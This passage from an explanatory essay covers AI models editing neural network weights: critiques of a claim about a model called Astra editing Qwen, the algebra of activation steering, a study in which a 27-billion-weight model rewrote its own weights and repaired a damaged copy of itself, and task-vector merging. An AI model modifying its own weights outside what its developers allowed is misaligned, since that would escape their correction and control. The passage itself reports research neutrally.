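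Critics also dispute that Astra worked directly with the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra read raw weights without tools only in experiments on tiny networks of at most 172,000 weights. To edit Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps.

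Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, classify the edit as activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction. The algebra is short. If an edit subtracts the product vuᵀ from a weight matrix W, then for an input x the layer's output changes from Wx to

Wx − (u·x)v.

The edit pushes in a fixed direction, v, with a strength, u·x, that depends on the input. On this account, Astra cleverly chose the direction using short examples of repetitive and normal text. The dispute is about how general the ability is. Either way, the edit created weights that training had not produced, without using a second parent model.

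Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model edited its weights, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. A model from the same family with 2 billion weights made no edit.

The 27B model also repaired a damaged copy of itself by replacing the values in a corrupted matrix, which raised the copy's accuracy on six image tests from 7% to 70%. Cells can repair broken DNA by copying the matching stretch from an intact chromosome, which is a form of recombination. The model made its repair without access to the original values, so the repair was closer to a directed mutation.

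An edited model can still be a parent in a merge. The difference between the edited and original weights is a task vector, so a developer could add the repair for Qwen's repetition to other fine-tunes of the same model. Adding the full vector would preserve the size of the edit, while averaging the edited model with an unedited one would halve it, perhaps leaving too little to stop the repetition.
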